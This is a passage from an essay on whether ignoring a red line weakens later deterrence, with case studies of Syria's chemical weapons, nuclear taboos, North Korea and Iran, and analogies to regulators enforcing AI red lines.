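The Soviet case fits Schelling's argument even less well. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, spent four years making threats over Berlin and backing down. Yet when the same American officials faced him over Soviet missiles in Cuba, a year after the 1961 Berlin confrontation, they were convinced that he would answer a forceful move against Cuba by attacking Berlin, according to *Red lines and red herrings* (Press and Lind, 2013). NATO officials had considered whether he could carry out a threat and whether it would serve his interests, and had paid little attention to his record.

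In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, Press also observes that leaders guard their own record of keeping commitments but ignore their adversary's. The article suggests that leaders may think the other side is aggressive by nature, so that its past retreats don't reassure them.

If Press is right, people who draw AI red lines should worry less about the lines already ignored and more about whether anyone has the power and the motive to enforce the next one. A regulator with a poor record would still be believed if it acquired the legal power to shut down a data centre and a strong reason to use it. But Press limits his claim. He says that power and interests drive credibility "at least during crises" (quoted in Marquez (2014), *Daryl Press in “The Atlantic”*), and most of the disagreement between him and his critics is about that limit.

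### Counting who gets challenged

If backing down does no harm, states that have recently backed down should be challenged no more often than others. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this on a data set of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other.

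They scored a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force. The penalty was 1 in the following year and fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero after a decade. They treated fighting and winning as a sign of resolve, and did not score stalemates and compromises, which observers could interpret as either resolve or weakness.

The researchers also had to account for states that pick fights to repair their image. To show resolve after Vietnam, for example, President Gerald Ford's administration responded aggressively when Cambodia seized an American container ship in 1975. If the researchers had counted every dispute after a retreat, they would have mistaken such fights for challenges by others, so they counted only disputes that somebody else started.

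| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not having yielded in ten years | More than 2.5 times as likely to face a challenge |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the country had been in | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the opponent it had yielded to | About 60 per cent more likely |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50 per cent more likely |

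The second row matters because quarrelsome countries have more chances both to yield and to be challenged. Controlling for this made the effect smaller but did not remove it. The controls also covered military strength, distance, alliances and democracy. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say the effect of a bad reputation is about as large as the drop in the likelihood of conflict when both countries are democracies.

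A doubled risk can still be small. The data set contains about a dozen incidents a year worldwide, so in most years most countries will not be challenged by any given rival, whether or not they have just backed down.

Under Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, a country would face repeated challenges because it had been weak all along. In one test, the researchers compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years, and the effect remained, so a permanent weakness could not have produced it. A temporary weakness still might have, because a country with a bankrupt treasury or a mutinous army could back down this year and be challenged again next year even if nobody had learned anything from the first challenge. To rule that out, researchers would need countries to back down at random.

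Yielding in a dispute also differs somewhat from ignoring a breach of a red line. A country that yields has given in to a demand, usually one backed by military force. A regulator that fails to act on a forbidden AI model may have been slow, divided or unsure of the facts. Inaction has more innocent explanations than yielding does, so observers should infer less from it.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite research in which governments that made concessions to separatist rebels faced more challenges than those that held firm, and countries that honoured their alliances found partners more easily and got better terms. Such research accelerated in the 2010s, according to *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, an overview from NIDS, Japan's defence research institute. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent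 books, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler see an important step towards consensus that reputation matters, though Yarhi-Milo was not a neutral judge.

### Before a crisis and during one

The two sides can both be largely right, because they studied different moments. Press read what leaders said during crises, so his evidence is about immediate deterrence, which means getting an opponent to back down once a crisis has begun. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted how often disputes started, which measures general deterrence, or discouraging others from starting a crisis.

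A government's past conduct should matter more before a crisis than during one. Beforehand, a would-be challenger has little else to go on and does not want to reveal its plans by asking. Once the crisis begins, the challenger can watch the government's troops and listen to its diplomats, which gives it better evidence than past conduct does.

Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought Britain would negotiate instead of fighting. He pointed to its conduct since the Suez crisis of 1956 and its abandonment of 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Argentina might never have invaded if Britain had been firmer in those cases. After the invasion, the Argentines discovered that the British did not regard the Falklands as just another colony. A historian who read only the records from after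 the landing would find little sign that Britain's reputation had mattered, although it had helped to cause the war.

Reputation can also affect leaders' thinking when nobody mentions it. Press contrasts past conduct with interests, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that leaders partly infer an opponent's interests from its past conduct. Leaders may remember concluding that Britain cares little about its colonies but forget that they drew this conclusion from Suez. *Fighting for credibility*, a study of American conflicts with weaker states from 1991 to 2013, similarly criticises sceptics for sidestepping the question of how adversaries get their information.

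Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, was unusually open about why he doubted that the United States would accept the casualties needed to overthrow him. He recalled that it had "departed Lebanon immediately when some marines were killed" in 1983, and its withdrawal from Somalia and caution in Kosovo strengthened his belief. But the United States overthrew him in 2003, so a reputation can influence an opponent's decision and still be a poor guide to what will happen.

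#### What the crises leave out

A state's reputation also affects which crises occur, so studying only crises can hide reputation's influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten rivals consider challenging a state known to be firm. Only the two most determined do so, and one retreats when threatened. Another state is known to be soft, so six rivals challenge it, and three retreat when threatened. Both states' threats succeed half the time. Someone comparing the outcomes would conclude that reputation made no difference, although the soft state had three times as many crises.

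Challengers may also adjust their demands to the state they face, asking a soft state for a province but a firm one for only a fishing ground. The soft state might then resist more often simply because challengers demand more of it.

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain studied American crises since the Second World War and found that the success of American threats did not depend on whether the United States had carried out earlier ones. In a War on the Rocks reply to her critics, she accepted that a state's record probably has some influence on potential adversaries, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. Her evidence is a good reason to doubt that a broken threat ruins the next one once a confrontation has started. The main objection to her work is that it provides little evidence about the confrontations that firmness prevented.

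The statistics on who gets challenged are also subject to selection bias. Leaders choose when to back down, and presumably do so most readily when they expect it to do them little harm. The measured effect of backing down may therefore understate the damage from abandoning a widely watched commitment.

General deterrence usually matters most for AI red lines. A developer decides months ahead whether to train a model that might cross a line, when the official who will judge the case may not yet have been appointed. The developer must therefore guess from the record, much as Costa Méndez did. But if a regulator has already sent inspectors and frozen a company's accounts, its failure to do so last year will matter much less.

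### When carrying out the threat makes things worse

Schwartz argues in *Dovish Reputation Theory* that carrying out threats sometimes hurts a government's reputation rather than helping it. Fighting can leave a country's public and leaders so tired of war that they are less willing to fight next time, and adversaries notice. He bases this on survey experiments in the United States and Britain, statistical analysis, and historical cases, including Vietnam.

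*Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), from the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, describes the theory of a researcher the foundation funded. He expects war weariness when a war aims at regime change, involves few direct security interests, costs a great deal or ends in defeat. The foundation applies the theory to the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026. Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *New York Times* that President Donald Trump had promised to back Iranian protesters and been criticised when nothing happened. She thought this "was in the back of his mind" when he attacked, and she expected the war to strengthen deterrence. The foundation thinks the war may weaken deterrence, given how many Americans opposed it in polls. It is too early to know who is right.

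Responding to one challenge can also use up the resources needed to respond to the next. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* describes a survey in which respondents ranked ways of deterring China. They put American conventional forces and stronger alliances at the top and standing firm against other rivals much lower. They ranked standing firm lower still when told that it would weaken American forces. The survey measured what respondents think would deter China, and nobody has tested whether China's leaders agree.

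*Statements of Resolve* (McManus, 2017) found that firm public statements by American presidents could coerce adversaries, but only when the president seemed able to follow through. McManus coded the statements and analysed them statistically, and also studied three Cold War cases. Whether a president seemed able to follow through depended on military strength and domestic politics, such as his popularity and whether the people who could block him were hawkish. Likewise, if an AI regulator lost its legislature's support by punishing one company, developers might fear it less afterwards.

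### How far a reputation travels

Schelling expected a retreat to damage a state's credibility everywhere. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a state that backed down lost the most credibility with the opponent that had won the concession, but also lost some with countries that had only watched.

The type of issue made more difference. A country that had backed down over territory in the previous year was more than 15 times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not backed down in ten years. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, which could have been due to chance.

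A country's bad reputation, however, had about the same effect whether or not the leader who had backed down was still in power. There may be exceptions. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth argue in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* that reputations attach more to whoever has more influence over the decision. A new president who decides alone may get something close to a fresh start, while one who has to follow a cabinet or a legislature inherits more of the old reputation. By the same logic, a new chief executive might restore faith in an AI company's promises if the previous one alone decided to break them, but probably not if the board and investors had pushed for it.

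Myrick and Wang (2026), in *Today Ukraine, Tomorrow Taiwan?*, divided the transfer of a reputation into three steps. After a defender responds weakly, a rival must first think less of it, then expect similar weakness in a different crisis, and finally want to act on that expectation. They tested this with an experiment in China in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. People who read about a weak American response thought the United States was less resolved, but their attitudes towards Taiwan did not change.

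The participants were not the officials who would decide on an invasion, and a few paragraphs about Ukraine could hardly outweigh everything they already believed about Taiwan. Still, the experiment shows how erosion can begin and then stop, since people can lose respect for an enforcer without wanting to act differently. Dartmouth's *Red Lines and Red Herrings* (2013) quotes Press and Lind making the same point about North Korea. They said it "strains credulity" that American reluctance over Syria would encourage an attack on a major US ally.

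If AI red lines follow the pattern for territory, ignoring a line against AI-assisted hacking would do the most damage to the next line against hacking and much less to one against biological weapons. That depends on which issues people treat as the same. A biosecurity official may see nothing in common between a stolen database and a new pathogen. But scientists and campaigners have published their AI red lines in lists under a single name, which makes it easier for a developer or a newspaper reader to treat what happens to one as evidence about the rest.

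## What happened after the Syrian red line was crossed?

President Obama drew his red line on 20 August 2012, while answering a question at a press conference. He warned of "enormous consequences" if the United States saw Syria's government moving or using chemical weapons in the civil war, and said this would change his calculations. He didn't say what the consequences would be or how large an attack would trigger them. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had a chemical weapons stockpile that included the nerve agent sarin. His officials valued the stockpile as a deterrent against Israel.

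The first recorded attack came four months after the line was drawn, in the city of Homs. *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, lists 33 chemical attacks by Syrian forces between then and mid-August 2013, at least eight of them with sarin. None brought a military response. Because the line was new, an earlier failure to enforce it can't explain why it didn't prevent the first attack.

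In *Fighting for credibility*, Frank Harvey and John Mitton count 11 unanswered attacks and say they think Assad was probing. Each time nothing happened, he had more reason to believe that Obama was bluffing. But Washington may sometimes have stayed silent because it was unsure what had happened. According to Schneider and Lütkefend, reporting in those months was haphazard, and Syrian doctors had little experience of recognising chemical injuries. As in the case of the regulator that notices only half of all crossings, Assad could not be sure whether Washington was unwilling to act or unsure of the facts.

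On 21 August 2013, Syrian forces fired sarin rockets into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. Harvey and Mitton put the death toll at about 1,400, including some 400 children. After that, Obama could no longer treat chemical attacks in Syria as minor or doubtful.

### The threat and the deal

Obama prepared air strikes, kept warships in the eastern Mediterranean and asked Congress to approve the strikes. On 3 September a Senate committee backed a draft resolution that would have given him 60 days for the operation, with another 30 if he needed them. Then the secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked at a press conference that Assad could avoid the strikes by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea at once. Obama postponed the strikes on 9 September, and five days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove and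 destroy the weapons. In October Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. By August 2014 foreign teams had destroyed everything Syria had declared.

It is not obvious that the United States ignored the crossing. It announced no penalty in 2012 and carried out no strike in 2013, but it got Syria to give up most of its chemical weapons. *Red Line Revisited* (Singh, 2016) recounts that Obama later said he was "very proud" of not striking, while his former Middle East adviser Phil Gordon thought he should have.

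Harvey and Mitton argue that the threat of force produced the deal, and that America's reputation made the threat believable. The United States had few interests in Syria, and its public was tired of war. Critics who relied on Press's research concluded that the threat was not credible and that Obama should drop it. By their reasoning, Assad should have conceded nothing. Instead he admitted for the first time that he had chemical weapons, and told inspectors where they were. Kerry had promised an "unbelievably small" strike, but NATO's bombing of Serbia over Kosovo in 1999 had lasted 78 days. Harvey and Mitton say that, given this precedent, neither Assad nor President Vladimir Putin of Russia could be confident that a small strike would stay small.

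The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Assad probably would not have given up his declared arsenal that September without a threat. But Harvey and Mitton infer Assad's and Putin's thinking largely from their actions. For instance, they write that Russian officials "no doubt" explained the danger to Assad. A fleet within range might have frightened him even if he knew nothing about the Kosovo intervention, which would also fit Press's theory that credibility comes partly from military power.

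Political scientists usually expect deterring someone from acting to be easier than making them give something up, because giving it up means yielding in public. Jeff Knopf, who co-wrote a book on the case, told Middlebury, the American college where he teaches, that in Syria "exactly the opposite happened". One likely reason is that the threat had changed. In 2012 Assad faced an unspecified consequence for using an unspecified amount of gas, but a year later he faced ships, a draft resolution and a clear demand.

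How much the deal achieved depends on what would have happened without it. *Selling Schelling Short*, an article on the credibility debate, points out that if Obama had let the matter go, a large chemical stockpile would have been unaccounted for during the later chaos in Syria and Iraq. *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* is more reserved, calling the outcome a partial success because Syria gave up much, but not all, of its stock.

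### The record of attacks

Schneider and Lütkefend reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks up to April 2018 and accepted the 336 that had at least one highly reliable source or two independent secondary ones. They attribute about 98 per cent of the attacks to Syrian government forces and the rest to the Islamic State group. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had confirmed far fewer uses, just over 40 according to PRIF (2020), a German peace research institute. They had named a culprit in only nine, blaming the Syrian military for seven and Islamic State for two.

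About 90 per cent of the 336 attacks came after Ghouta, but the period after Ghouta was almost seven times as long as the period before it. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show that the government had learned it could do as it liked. Monthly rates, calculated from the study's list of incidents, are more informative.

| Period | Attacks by government forces | Per month | Known to involve sarin |
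|---|---|---|---|
| First attack to the eve of Ghouta (December 2012 to August 2013) | 33 | 4 | 8 |
| Ghouta (21 August 2013) | 2 | – | 2 |
| Threatened strikes and start of disarmament (to 2 April 2014) | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Chlorine campaign, no military response (to 6 April 2017) | 244 | 7 | 7 |
| After the first American strike (7 April 2017 to 7 April 2018) | 41 | 3 | 0 |

Chemical attacks nearly stopped while American strikes were a real possibility and inspectors were at work. The attacks resumed in April 2014, when rebels in Hama province threatened the main highway between Damascus and Aleppo, and there were 24 that month. Most now involved chlorine, which helicopters dropped in improvised barrel bombs.

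Chlorine suited a government that wanted to go on using gas without provoking another crisis. Syria needed it to purify water, so the disarmament deal let the government keep it, although the treaty bans its use as a weapon. It also kills far fewer people than sarin. Medical workers in opposition areas counted 188 deaths and more than 5,000 injuries from chlorine in the whole war. This was a case of salami tactics, in which each attack was too small on its own to bring back the warships.

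Other governments referred the 2014 attacks to investigators and took no military action. Schneider and Lütkefend believe this confirmed to Assad that the red line had been "an exit rather than an entry ramp" for the United States. Sarin attacks then resumed. They list one poorly documented case in 2015, three in December 2016 and three more in the spring of 2017, ending with an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April. Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or made more.

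#### After the missile strikes

Three days after Khan Shaykhun, the United States, now under President Donald Trump, fired missiles at a Syrian airbase. The list contains no sarin attacks after the strike. But chlorine attacks continued, and the total number of attacks by government forces fell by only about a third from the year before. Assad seems to have taken the strike as a penalty for using sarin and not for using gas in general.

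On 7 April 2018 chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma, the last rebel-held town outside Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France struck government sites. This time chlorine attacks almost stopped as well. Schneider and Lütkefend had found no new ones by early 2019. Their update, *The Syrian Regime's Approach to Chemical Warfare* (2020), records the last attack on 19 May 2019, with chlorine rockets at the village of Kbanah. The American government took four months to confirm that attack, and no strike followed.

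If the strikes caused these changes, a government can recover credibility after years of unanswered crossings. That would be closer to the regulator that repairs its reputation with one response than to Kreps and Wilson's chain store, which loses its reputation for good. But the president had also changed, so Assad may have concluded that Trump was more willing to use force than Obama without changing his view of the United States.

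### Need and supply

A government also uses less gas when it has fewer battles to fight. Kasapoğlu writes in *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (2019) that Assad's planners treated chemical weapons as tactical battlefield weapons, contrary to intelligence estimates that they were a last resort. The timing of the attacks supports him. *The Syrian Chemical Weapons Complex* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2020) matches the peaks in attacks to the fighting in Hama in 2014, Idlib in 2015, Aleppo in 2016 and Eastern Ghouta in 2018.

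Much of this gas fell well behind the front. During the government's retreat from Idlib in 2015, only three of its 58 chlorine attacks hit areas contested at the time. The government wanted to make life unbearable in areas that sheltered rebels, so that civilians would flee or press the fighters to give up. This worked in Douma, where residents who remembered the sarin of 2013 demanded a settlement, and the town surrendered the day after the chlorine attack. The allied missiles arrived six days later, after the government had won the battle for which it had been using gas.

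Falling need probably explains part of the decline after 2018, but I doubt it explains all of it.

That summer the helicopter units behind many of the chlorine attacks moved south for another offensive, and the researchers recorded no gas attacks there. The allies had not hit those helicopters, so the units could still have dropped chlorine.

Assad also had little sarin left once foreign teams had destroyed the declared stock, so the shift to chlorine is weaker evidence that he feared punishment than it seems. Reporting improved during the war, so some of the rise after 2013 may come from better records. And we can't observe what Assad would have done if Obama had struck in 2013 or had never drawn a line. The monthly figures fit the view that Assad responded to threats he believed, but they can't show how much of his conduct resulted from Obama's decision not to strike.

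### A weakened threat and a weakened norm

Obama's red line was a threat that rested on a much older norm against chemical weapons, and the damage to the threat could differ from the damage to the norm. A norm weakens when people stop believing that the act is wrong, or stop expecting others to condemn it. When a village's only policeman retires, for example, burglars have less to fear, but the neighbours still think burglary is wrong.

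Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, thinks the norm survived. In a guest post on the blog Duck of Minerva two months after Ghouta, Price (2013) argued that the attack had reinforced it. Both sides in the war denied using gas, which suggested that neither thought it could admit to using it and still be seen as a legitimate government. He wrote this before most of the recorded attacks, but he held to his conclusion six years later. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, Price (2019) judged the norm by the nature of the violations, the reactions of third parties, how closely states' beliefs and practice match it, and the institutions that implement it.

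Price has good evidence on institutions. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, and the Security Council created a joint investigation in 2015 to identify those responsible. Russia vetoed the investigation's renewal in November 2017, but the OPCW's members gave the organisation's staff a similar task in June 2018. The reactions of other states were mixed. More than 40 governments blamed a Syrian general and his associates for chlorine attacks, while Russia shielded Assad in the Security Council. Price's case is weakest on the violations, since there were hundreds over more than six years.

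Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, who study how norms weaken, distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is right, and consider the second kind more dangerous to the norm. Syria and Russia argued about who had used gas and whether an attack had happened, but did not claim that governments were entitled to gas their citizens.

Denial is ambiguous evidence, because a government may deny an attack only to avoid punishment. But Assad's government kept denying its chemical attacks between 2014 and 2017, when it had little reason to expect punishment. That is easier to explain if admitting them would have hurt its standing with its allies or other governments.

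There is also a risk of treating every outcome as evidence that the norm survived. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists what commentators believed the norm had withstood by 2016, including the absence of military strikes, the Security Council's failure to agree on how to assign blame for Ghouta, and the poor prospects of prosecuting anyone. If the norm could survive all this and any number of further attacks, the claim that it survived would be impossible to refute. Clearer signs of collapse would be a government openly defending its use of gas, or armies starting to train and stockpile for chemical war.

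A norm can also do harm while staying strong. The book *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that applying the taboo made the Syrian crisis worse. It could have done so by drawing attention away from other ways of killing. Obama's red line covered only chemical attacks. In the final campaign against Eastern Ghouta, Schneider and Lütkefend recorded 19 chlorine attacks, while local rescuers counted more than 23,000 projectiles.

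#### Chemical weapons outside Syria

Brookes (2019), in *Syria's Use of Chemical Weapons Demands Further U.S. Action*, feared that others would come to see chemical weapons as acceptable. Several cases since Ghouta seem to support his concern. In February 2017, attackers killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's ruler, by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face at an airport in Malaysia. In March 2018, according to the British government, Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent. In 2020, German tests found a Novichok agent in the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The United States has since accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, in Ukraine.

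These cases came after Ghouta, but Ghouta did not necessarily cause them. North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and both it and Russia had their own weapons programmes and reasons for wanting particular people dead. The Salisbury poisoning also came 11 months after the United States bombed a Syrian airbase in response to a sarin attack, which does not fit a simple story about impunity. North Korea and Russia denied responsibility, as Assad had.

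Russia is the country most likely to have applied a lesson from Syria. Its diplomats negotiated the 2013 deal, defended Assad at the United Nations and ended the investigation that was attributing chemical attacks to his forces, so they knew how much a government could get away with if it disputed the evidence and had a veto. But nobody has produced a Russian document or witness showing that this knowledge influenced the decision to use Novichok in Salisbury. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats after that attack, a much faster collective response than the early chlorine attacks in Syria had brought.

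## What do nuclear red lines show?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Other nuclear red lines have held less well. North Korea tested bombs after several governments had told it not to, and Iran enriched uranium well past the point at which Israel had said it would act. Since 2022 Russia has hinted at nuclear war over arms for Ukraine, and most of the arms have arrived anyway. The outcomes differ partly because responding would have been much riskier in some cases than in others.

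### The line nobody has crossed since 1945

Tannenwald (1999) argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* that this restraint reflects a taboo, a norm so strong that people find using nuclear weapons too repellent even to consider. She considers the usual explanation, deterrence, wrong or incomplete. Deterrence means that a country holds back because it may be bombed in return, but the United States also held back in Vietnam, where the Vietcong guerrillas had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

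Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, lists three ways in which opposition to nuclear weapons might restrain a leader: through the leader's own conscience, voters and opinion abroad. American officials did worry about opinion abroad. In the 1950s the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that using nuclear weapons against a new Soviet blockade of Berlin "would surely cost us our allies". But a leader could fear losing allies without feeling any moral revulsion.

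If there is a taboo, ordinary people should reject a nuclear strike even when it would be useful. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested this on Americans. (Press is the political scientist who doubts that past retreats damage credibility.) Participants read an invented news story about terrorists who had stolen Russian nuclear weapons and were keeping them at a base in Syria. The researchers varied how likely a conventional attack was to succeed, and Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* gives the results:

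| Chance of success, nuclear against conventional | Favoured the nuclear strike | Would approve if they learned of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% against 90% | About 20% | Nearly 48% |
| 90% against 70% | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| 90% against 45% | 68.6% | 77.2% |

Each group had only about 150 people, so true support could be eight points above or below the 51.4 per cent measured, and may not have been a majority. But the rise from about 20 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. Press said he had expected to need a big military advantage to change people's minds, but found that "you barely have to put a finger on the scale". In another version, the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work but would kill 25,000 Syrian civilians, compared with 100 for the conventional strike, and 39 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike.

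*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) made the choice more like the one President Truman faced in 1945. In its scenario, Iran has attacked an American warship and Congress has declared war. The president can send troops to Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 American lives, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. According to *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56 per cent of a representative sample preferred the nuclear bomb. When a different group read that conventional bombing would kill the same number of civilians, 67 per cent preferred the conventional bombing to an invasion.

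The 11-point gap roughly measures how much people object to nuclear weapons as such, beyond their objection to killing civilians, and it is small for a taboo. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 60 per cent would approve of a nuclear strike that killed 2 million Iranians, though approving of a president's decision is easier than making it. When the researchers offered a peace deal that let Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power, 41.1 per cent chose the deal and 40.3 per cent still wanted the nuclear strike, according to War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*.

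In ordinary polls, by contrast, approval of the atomic bombings fell from 85 per cent of Americans in 1945 to 46 per cent in 2015. Sagan and Valentino point out that none of those polls made people choose between using the bomb and saving the lives of their own soldiers. People may sincerely support a red line until keeping to it requires a sacrifice from them.

Foreign opinion may also be less of a restraint than Dulles thought. In three experiments in the United States and one in India, Schwartz varied which country dropped the bomb. He had predicted that people would judge an ally more harshly than their own government, but found no significant difference. Support for nuclear use ranged from 37 to 54 per cent even when a foreign country was responsible, he reported in Lawfare. None of the targets in his scenarios could have hit back with nuclear weapons, which probably made people more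 willing to approve.

#### Who keeps the line?

The public does not order nuclear strikes. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, asked American military officers and strategists the same kind of question and found them much more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons were also more reluctant. The red line may therefore depend on a fairly small group of people who have thought about what crossing it would mean.

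Public opinion does influence that group, however. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) asked British members of parliament and British and American officials to advise their leader after a hypothetical Iranian chemical attack on their troops. Those who read that 81 per cent of the public would back a nuclear response were more willing to recommend one. In a scenario where North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public support made a clear difference only to the British officials. The researchers suggest that other considerations matter more once somebody has broken the taboo.

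*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which reports on surveys using variations of the Iran story, concludes that people have no general attitude to nuclear weapons in war, because so much depends on the context and the person. These experiments suggest that eighty years without a nuclear attack is weak evidence of deep public conviction against one, but they don't show that the line is about to fail.

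Many people who oppose nuclear use accept a version of the erosion argument. Press and colleagues found that opponents mainly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow against America or its allies. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes a later study by Sagan and Valentino in which participants read arguments for and against a strike side by side. The warning about precedent reduced support even after people had read the reply to it, while moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects. Nobody knows whether the warning is correct, but people who believe that one crossing would lead to more have a reason to prevent the first, so the belief helps to protect the line.

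### North Korea kept going

In 1985, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected it of hiding plutonium, it refused them access to two sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The UN Security Council asked it to reconsider. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, then made a deal under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed.

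| Step | Earlier warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the NPT, January 2003 | The Security Council had urged it to stay in 1993 | No UN sanctions, and six-country talks from August |
| First nuclear test, October 2006 | The American and South Korean presidents had said in 2003 that they would "not tolerate" North Korean nuclear weapons | UN sanctions within a week, and a disarmament deal in February 2007 |
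| Second nuclear test, May 2009 | The Security Council had demanded no further tests | A wider arms embargo and cargo inspections |
| First intercontinental missile test, July 2017 | President-elect Donald Trump had written in January, "It won't happen!" | A ban on its exports of coal, iron and seafood |
| Sixth nuclear test, September 2017 | Trump had threatened "fire and fury" in August | Limits on its oil imports, then summits with Trump in 2018 and 2019 |

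North Korea's case seems to fit the erosion argument. The country took each forbidden step, survived the response and went on to the next. Governments also kept moving the line. On the day of North Korea's first nuclear test, President George W. Bush warned it against passing nuclear material to anyone else. American intelligence agencies later concluded that North Korea had been helping Syria build a reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007. The United States continued negotiating with North Korea, and in 2008 removed it from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

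If each weak response had made the next step easier, however, the gaps between steps should have kept shrinking. The gaps between the six nuclear tests were about 31, 45, 35, 8 and 12 months, and North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since 2017. The two short gaps came under Kim Jong Un, who took power at the end of 2011 and pushed hard for a warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. His engineers' progress explains the timing at least as well as any lesson about American resolve. The pause after 2017 doesn't show that the threats had become effective again either, since he may have had the test data he needed.

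North Korea also had little to learn about whether its opponents would attack. Its artillery can hit Seoul, the South Korean capital, so an American attack could have led to a great many deaths at any time since the 1990s. Its opponents therefore had little credibility to lose, like the regulator whom nobody expected to act. They did respond to the crossings with sanctions, which grew much harsher, but North Korea valued the bomb more than what the sanctions took away.

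The crossings also did less damage elsewhere than one might have feared. No other country has openly tested its first nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2006. Other governments could see that North Korea had escaped an attack but had also become poor and isolated, and most of them did not want a bomb anyway.

### Iran and the line that came back

Uranium for power stations usually contains up to 5 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium for bombs contains about 90 per cent. Most of the work of enrichment is in the early stages, so a country with a stock at 20 per cent is already close to bomb grade. The red line that Netanyahu drew at the United Nations in September 2012 was the point at which Iran would have enough 20 per cent uranium, roughly 250 kilograms, to enrich further for one bomb.

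Iran stayed below the line for some years. It turned part of its 20 per cent enriched uranium into reactor fuel, which is harder to use in a bomb, and then stopped enriching to that level under an interim agreement in November 2013. In 2015 it accepted limits of 3.67 per cent on enrichment and 300 kilograms on its stockpile in return for relief from sanctions. Netanyahu's threat may have helped, but so did the sanctions and the offer to lift them, and nobody can separate their effects.

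Trump withdrew from the 2015 agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. Iran resumed enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent that April. By May 2022 inspectors reported that it had 43 kilograms of uranium at 60 per cent, about enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had reached the position that Netanyahu had vowed to prevent. Foreign governments blamed Israel for sabotage and assassinations, but no country openly attacked the enrichment plants, and by May 2025 the stock had grown about tenfold.

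On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military commanders and scientists. On 22 June, American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026.

An Iranian official who judged Israel by its record of redrawn lines would have had good reason to think this one was dead, and would still have been wrong. One reason is that Iran did not cross the line once and then go home. It kept the uranium, so its opponents could decide to act in any later year. If $q$ is the chance that they act in a given year, the chance that they act at some point in $n$ years is

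$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If a red line has a 10 per cent chance of being enforced each year, the chance that it is enforced at least once is 27 per cent over three years and 65 per cent over ten. A line that seems unlikely to be enforced in any given year can therefore still be dangerous to ignore for long. The same would apply to a company that keeps a forbidden AI model on the market, provided that the authorities can still punish it later.

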